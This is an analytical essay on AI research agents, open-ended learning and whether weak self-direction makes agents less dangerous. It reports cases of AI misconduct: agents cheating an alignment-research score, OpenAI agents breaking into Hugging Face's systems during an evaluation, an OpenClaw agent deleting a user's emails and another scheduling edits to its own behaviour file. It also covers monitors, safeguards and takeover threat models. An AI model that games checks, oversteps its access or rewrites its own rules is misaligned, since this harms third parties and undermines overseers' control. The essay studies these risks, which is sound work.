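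The harness accounts for some of the difficulty. A software fault wiped the working context 14 times in one run and 5 times in the other, although the two papers were about equally bad. As a check, the team repeated the question on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, which restarted the agent if it stopped too soon. This agent improved on the earlier runs by finding a dataset with a real shift, but it again ran weak experiments and contributed nothing new. Whereas the earlier agents underspent, this one spent all $3,000 in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused. These models therefore don't all underspend, but they may share a weakness in planning long projects.

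Neither model was the strongest of 2026. The study came before Astra, whose rise on ARC-AGI-3 shows how quickly such results can become outdated.

### The same model with a score to raise

Claude Opus 4.8 did much better at research when it got a numerical score for its work. In their August 2026 report, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used it to look for training methods that make small language models behave better. They studied ten kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with harmful requests.

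Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a method, and trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark $b$, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}.$$

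A method that raises a benchmark score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, which penalizes uneven results. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third scores 0.40, compared with 0.57 under an ordinary average.

The best methods improved all ten behaviours, and also worked on a benchmark that the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times as large. However, the full report shows that the models' ability to follow precise instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Anthropic, which supported the work, says the methods achieved their results "without degrading capabilities", but the check was too coarse to count these drops as failures.

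The team also collected ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. On all seven problems for which people submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and six researchers closed 20% on average, but by Anthropic's account the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

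In a more careful comparison, the team started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own starting point in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. So once people had defined the problem and the score, agents could choose an approach without human advice.

The agents chose fairly conventional methods. Of the methods proposed for sycophancy, 98% used the same published technique, and 95% of those for power seeking used one family of methods. When the team added a language model that rejected unoriginal proposals, the methods became more novel and scored at least as well on the benchmarks. In simulated conversations, however, the more novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. More original methods were therefore not consistently better, and agents could do well by refining published ones. The researchers in the shadow evaluations might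 have rejected many of these methods too.

So the score explains only part of the contrast between the two studies. In the alignment study, an attempt took about half an hour, the agents could read one another's results, and a familiar method was good enough if it worked. The score also had the usual drawback that agents sometimes cheated to improve it. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that reran the same method in the hope of a luckier result. Chen and colleagues say that their findings may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, and that agents have nothing to work towards when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark.

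### One paper past the first reviewers

The AI Scientist, described in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, March 2026), carries out more of the research process. A language model first builds an archive of research ideas within a field that the user names, explains why each would be interesting, and discards any that are too close to existing papers. This step is similar to earlier work by Jeff Clune, one of the paper's senior authors. The system then writes the code, runs the experiments, writes a manuscript and reviews it.

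The team submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, another leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance. The team withdrew it, as planned from the start, but the organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it otherwise.

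This result shows less than "passed peer review" suggests. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions. If each of the three papers had independently had that chance, there would have been a 97% chance of at least one acceptance, and about two would have been accepted on average. People also picked the most promising outputs at every stage, though they didn't edit them. The workshop's theme was negative results, which suited the system because its experiment hadn't worked. The team judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* reports that Clune and other experts considered the accepted paper mediocre.

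The claim that the system's papers improve with newer models depends on an automated reviewer. Lu and colleagues show that this reviewer predicts conference decisions about as well as people do, with a balanced accuracy of 66% for both on papers from after its training. But it tends to err by accepting papers, while people tend to err by rejecting them. It accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for human reviewers in an earlier experiment. The upward trend may well be real, but the reviewer is too lenient to be a good test of whether a paper is good enough.

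Clune's larger aim is a community of AI agents that build on one another's discoveries. In UBC's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026), he says this could become "an open-ended process of endless scientific discovery". None of the three workshop papers built on another, so they don't test that idea.

### Who sets the priorities in the laboratories

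By the companies' own figures, agents are doing a growing share of research work, while people still decide what the work is for. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Use is uneven, with the heaviest users spending more than ten times as much as typical researchers (Fortune, 2026). People intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

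OpenAI says its staff still set research priorities, choose which ideas and results to follow up, and make deployment decisions. It sorted the text its agents wrote by type of work and found that only a minimal share was high-level planning. This is consistent with the statement but weak evidence for it, because the measure counts text, and a decision to abandon a project may take one sentence while the project's code takes thousands of lines.

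Reuters reported on 17 September that, according to Anthropic, Claude "leads" 26% of the work of building the company's next models, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and people still supervised the work. Leading a piece of work also doesn't mean deciding that the company should do it. In a June essay summarised by The Decoder, Anthropic placed itself on a path where efficiency keeps rising and people keep control of the direction.

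If agents stay weak at choosing what to pursue, this could limit how much they speed up research. AI as Normal Technology argues this using Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. Under this rule, the part of a process that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole can get. Suppose researchers spend a fifth of their time on decisions that agents can't speed up, and agents make everything else a hundred times faster. Research would then be only about 4.8 times faster. The one-fifth figure is hypothetical, and none of the companies' measurements gives the real share.

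## Does missing self-direction make AI agents less dangerous?

If agents are poor at choosing what to pursue, that may limit the harm they can do as well as the research they can speed up. The reassuring argument goes like this:

1. An AI agent that posed a general danger, for example by taking lasting control away from people, would have to direct itself.
2. Today's agents have proved themselves mainly on bounded tasks, where someone else supplies the goal and the check.
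3. Open-endedness research shows that self-direction doesn't come automatically with skill at such tasks.
4. So dangerous general agents are further off than the task results suggest.

Some researchers make parts of this argument, but most don't draw its conclusion. Chen and colleagues write in their survey of self-improvement research that open-ended self-improvement "remains bounded by grounding requirements, collapse dynamics, and compute constraints". Their main safety concern is systems that change their own standard of success. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), groups of agents are usually "given some goals and an automated evaluator". Hughes and colleagues argue that skill isn't enough for open-endedness, which is "unlikely to arise for free by training on ever-larger datasets". But they see this as a reason to build open-ended systems, and in 2024 they thought that only a few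 steps might remain.

### Harm within an assigned task

An agent can do serious harm while working on a goal someone gave it. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which investigated the intrusion, reported that the agents' apparent aim was mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

The agents chose to break in as a step toward completing their assigned task. Any long task requires an agent to choose many steps, so it can choose a harmful one even when someone else set the goal.

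An agent may do harm without even setting itself a new subgoal. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025, updated 2026) describes an agent in the OpenClaw harness that was working on a user's email. The user had told it to ask before acting, but the harness lost that instruction when it condensed a conversation that had grown too long. The agent began deleting emails, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. Sheth and colleagues use the case to illustrate how unpredictable open-ended systems are. The case seems better evidence that ordinary assigned work is already risky, because the agent was still pursuing its task.

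Such incidents are arguably limited, because the task eventually ends and people can repair the damage. To take lasting control, an agent would have to find new goals as circumstances changed, perhaps for years, and keep what worked. This argument is fair, but it is reassuring only about lasting control, and even there a broad enough assigned goal can substitute for self-direction. An agent told to make a company as profitable as possible would never run out of subgoals, and a malicious person could assign a more harmful goal.

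Persistence is also easy to add from outside the agent. Eko's agents often stopped, and a fixed message was enough to restart them without suggesting what to do. A few lines of code could do the same for an agent doing something harmful.

### What bounded tests leave unknown

Agents have proved themselves mainly on bounded tasks, partly because the tests set the overall goal for them. The shadow evaluations are more informative because they gave agents room to use their own judgment. The agents used it badly, but the sample is very small.

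Chen and colleagues also sort systems by who or what approves an improvement. In most, approval depends on an automatic signal, and a person audits the outcome. Few systems propose, check and apply their own improvements without human review, and even fewer also rewrite their own definition of "better". This fits the argument that missing self-direction makes AI agents less dangerous, but the survey covers only published papers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies disclose at most part of their work, which hides the most advanced systems in particular. The field is also growing quickly, with the number of papers per quarter in the survey's initial collection rising from single digits in early 2024 to about 500 in the second quarter of 2026.

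### Does self-direction come with ability?

Hughes and colleagues doubt that scaling alone produces open-endedness, because producing things that stay new and learnable for an observer means continually adapting to what the observer has already seen. A model could learn to do this from a fixed dataset only if the data showed how discoveries happen, including the false starts, and people rarely record that process neatly. The scientific method, by contrast, includes the experience of discovery, since it involves forming a hypothesis, testing it against evidence, and writing down the result.

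This reasoning concerns models that learn passively from human data. Companies now also use reinforcement learning to train agents on tasks where they act and see the results, and the reasoning applies less directly to these agents. People still choose the goals for this training, and it may teach an agent to experiment without teaching it which experiments matter.

Eko provides the most direct evidence that self-direction can appear without dedicated training. Cloos and colleagues used an otherwise unmodified coding assistant and compared three Claude models, the most capable of which showed far more playful activity than the other two. If that trend continues, stronger models might acquire self-direction as a by-product of other training.

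The trend isn't general, however. GPT-5.5 was also a strong model but did much less on the island, and Gemini 3 Pro did worse than its predecessor in the Picbreeder experiment. Something other than general ability must matter, perhaps the character that a company trains into its model. Inventing a game with twelve cubes is also very different from judging which of several projects deserves a year's work. The research therefore supports the claim that self-direction doesn't come automatically with skill, but not the stronger claim that only dedicated training could produce it.

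Agents may soon gain abilities they now lack. Much of what earlier systems added, such as Voyager's skill library and the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, is ordinary software around a model whose weights don't change. An engineer can add this software to a stronger model in an afternoon, although making it useful is harder. On ARC-AGI-3, exploring without instructions looked like a deep weakness of AI agents in March 2026, but by September it no longer did.

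*From AGI to ASI* gives a different reason to expect slow progress. It argues that current models have no mechanism for discovering a concept such as force from scratch. If superhuman AI requires new concepts of this kind, it would have to test them in the physical world, so it could improve only as fast as experiments allow. This argument concerns forming concepts rather than choosing goals, and an agent could be good at either one and bad at the other.

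A high score on bounded tasks is little evidence that an agent would start a harmful long-term project on its own. But this doesn't mean that agents that would do so are years away, or that today's agents are safe to leave alone with a task.

### Why open-endedness might be essential

Hughes and colleagues argue almost the reverse, that superhuman AI must be open-ended and that researchers should therefore build open-ended systems. Their reasoning has five steps:

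1. A superhuman intelligence can, by definition, accomplish a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match.
2. People accumulate knowledge and technology through open-ended invention.
3. A superhuman intelligence must therefore be capable of open-ended invention too.
4. A dataset collected in advance is unlikely to supply this ability, so the system will eventually have to create ideas, test them against evidence and learn what to learn from.
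5. The fastest route to superhuman AI is therefore to combine foundation models with open-ended algorithms.

The third step depends on what "a wide range of tasks" includes. If endless invention is among the tasks, the conclusion follows almost immediately from the definition of superhuman intelligence. If it isn't, a system could surpass everyone at programming, surgery and military planning as they exist today, and so be powerful enough to be dangerous, without producing an unending stream of new ideas.

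A second difficulty is that the definition of open-endedness depends on an observer. In their appendix, Hughes and colleagues note that an average Go player eventually can no longer learn from AlphaZero's play because its moves become too strange. They write that systems remain open-ended only while they can "educate" their observers.

By that standard, a superintelligence that no human could follow would be superhuman but not open-ended for humans. Hughes and colleagues' definition allows any observer, including the system itself, so they could appeal to a cleverer one. But in their conclusion they ask for novelty and learnability "for a human observer". On that reading, open-endedness is a condition for superhuman AI that people can use and understand, and superhuman AI that they can't understand remains possible without it.

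The argument also doesn't show that superhuman AI must choose its own goals. The appendix illustrates the definition with a research laboratory whose papers keep surprising a student elsewhere, although each paper helps the student understand the next. The example works equally well if a government chooses the laboratory's research problems. So even if Hughes and colleagues are right, their argument can't support the claim that a dangerous agent would have to direct itself.

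*Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) cites a related argument by Genewein and colleagues that if intelligence is a form of search, a suitable open-ended search will produce ever stronger general performance. If this is right, open-ended search would be enough to reach superhuman intelligence, though it may not be necessary.

### A definition based on useful information

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that novelty and learnability "do not fully capture open-endedness". An agent can keep producing behaviour that is new and learnable without getting better at anything. They propose to ask how much an agent must know about its environment to earn a given reward. The "bit-equivalent" of an expected reward $\rho$ is

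$$B_\rho=\inf_{A:\ \mathbb{E}[\bar r_\theta(A)]\ \ge\ \rho} I(\theta;A).$$

$\theta$ is the unknown facts about the environment, $A$ is the agent's action, $\bar r_\theta(A)$ is the average reward for that action, and $I(\theta;A)$ measures how much information about $\theta$ the choice of action reflects. $B_\rho$, the bit-equivalent of a reward $\rho$, is the least information an agent needs to expect a reward of at least $\rho$. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep earning rewards whose bit-equivalent, averaged over the run so far, grows in proportion to the length of the run.

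Most textbook problems fail this test. With eight slot machines, three bits are enough to specify which one to play, so an agent soon runs out of useful information to learn. It could keep measuring the payouts more precisely, but that wouldn't help it win more.

Zhu and Van Roy also construct an environment that passes. In effect, it is an endless row of switches, each with a fixed hidden value. The values follow a bell curve with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, so only about 16% are worth turning on. The agent can turn on any finite number of switches and receives the sum of their values, plus some noise. More good switches always remain, and the agent can find them only by testing. The researchers prove that a modified version of a standard exploration algorithm can keep learning useful things in this environment forever. The unmodified version fails because it chooses from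 the whole infinite row at once and can't select a finite set.

The agent in this example has a fixed reward and never chooses a goal. It never stops learning because the environment keeps rewarding new knowledge. If something similar holds for science or business, an agent with one assigned goal could keep becoming more capable without self-direction. That would further weaken the reassuring argument, although the proof covers only an idealised problem in which each action has an immediate reward and no later consequences.

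Another criticism, made in *TerraLingua* (2026), is that most definitions of open-endedness require researchers to choose the relevant features in advance, even though open-ended systems produce novelty that nobody can fully anticipate. Hughes and colleagues' definition has this weakness, since the observer must choose the loss beforehand. An observer who judges new molecules only by how well they bind to a target won't notice that one of them is a poison.

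### Unpredictable by design

Researchers in the field recognised this safety problem early. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, explain it by separating what a designer wants, what the algorithm rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue. In ordinary machine learning, designers usually reward what they want directly. For example, a designer who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the reward is often a guess about what might eventually lead to something valuable, so the designer influences the result indirectly, much as a regulator influences an economy.

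Ecoffet and colleagues' main example is biological evolution. It favours survival and reproduction, but it produced animals that pursue food and sex, and eventually people who use birth control. They think this gap made much of what people value possible, including art, justice and love. They therefore see a conflict with the usual aim of AI safety research, which is to keep an agent's incentives closely tied to its designer's. The example is less encouraging for a designer, because people are products of evolution and judge the result by their own values. Agents that outgrew their designer's incentives could likewise value an outcome that people don't.

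The evidence on whether such processes can be steered is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes within 30 generations. But cane toads released in Australia to control a pest did great ecological damage and had no effect on the pest.

Sheth and colleagues try to state the problem formally. An observer at time $t$ has a model $M_t$ of the system, and $h(A)$ is the harm that a product $A$ would cause. The estimated risk of a later product is

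$$R_t(A)=\mathbb{E}[h(A)\mid M_t],$$

and the product counts as acceptably safe if this is no more than a limit $\epsilon$. Approval fails over time if one product falls within the limit and a later one exceeds it. As written, however, both estimates use the observer's model from the same moment $t$, so the formula describes a danger that the observer already foresees. The more worrying case is a product that looks safe at time $t$ and turns out to be harmful.

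The risk comes from novelty combined with the power to act, so an open-ended system with access to a laboratory or the internet is a greater concern than Picbreeder. A program that only wrote ever more surprising poems would be unpredictable but harmless.

### When people can no longer follow

People can't guide a system whose products they don't understand. Hughes and colleagues point out that such a system would also stop being open-ended for those people, because they could no longer learn from it. They conclude that safety and usefulness require much the same thing, a system that helps its observers understand what it produces. This is true of a system that people intend to learn from, but a company that only wants profitable results might be content with one it doesn't understand.

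Readable records don't guarantee that anyone will notice a change. Sheth and colleagues relay a report of an OpenClaw agent that scheduled a nightly job to add new instructions to its own SOUL.md, the file that describes how it should behave. The instructions were in plain text, but the user didn't notice the changed behaviour for two weeks.

Sheth and colleagues also claim that speed, novelty and safety trade off unavoidably, so that improving any two makes the third worse. They cite OpenClaw, which reportedly reached 300,000 users and 5,400 shared skills within 60 days, while an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in its skill registry. This shows that a popular project can neglect security, but it doesn't show that the neglect was unavoidable. Novelty can also improve safety, for example in a search for new attacks on a system.

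Hughes and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to guide an open-ended system towards an objective effectively while keeping it open-ended. A system exploring all of mathematics might spend its time on obscure theorems if it had no guidance, but too much guidance could make it lose the stepping stones that made POET work.

### Proposed safeguards and the few tests

In 2020, Ecoffet and colleagues offered "few confident recommendations" and suggested experiments instead. They proposed splitting one open-ended run into several copies with different random seeds to see how much the copies diverge. They also suggested testing POET's walkers under altered physics, as an easy substitute for the real world. Their proposed benchmark requires a search to find as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall. The paper reports no results from these experiments.

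Sheth and colleagues list safeguards for running systems, which they present as research directions rather than solutions. Some of them have visible weaknesses.

- Cheap automatic monitors could screen every product and pass doubtful ones to people. They would have to recognise kinds of harm that nobody has seen before.
- An overseer could evolve along with the system. It might also become less accurate as it changed, and it would then approve the wrong things.
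- A system could explore only close to behaviour already known to be safe. It could then go further only as fast as someone checked new behaviour and extended the safe region.
- A limit on complexity or novelty could keep each product similar to the last. But small steps add up, and POET reached its hardest courses through small mutations.

The best-tested idea uses open-ended search to find weaknesses in ordinary models. Rainbow Teaming, a method from 2024, generates many different prompts intended to make a language model misbehave. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) reports that further training on such data made models safer. This is a real benefit, but the model stays fixed during the search, so the method doesn't test whether people can control a system that keeps changing.

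The Eko study comes closer to such a test, although its memory experiments were about learning. When Cloos and colleagues deleted one agent's notes on making extra cubes, it lost that ability and kept its others. Deleting a dangerous technique from an agent's files might work the same way. However, the researchers knew which technique to look for, and the agent could still throw the island's rock, so it could have rediscovered the trick.
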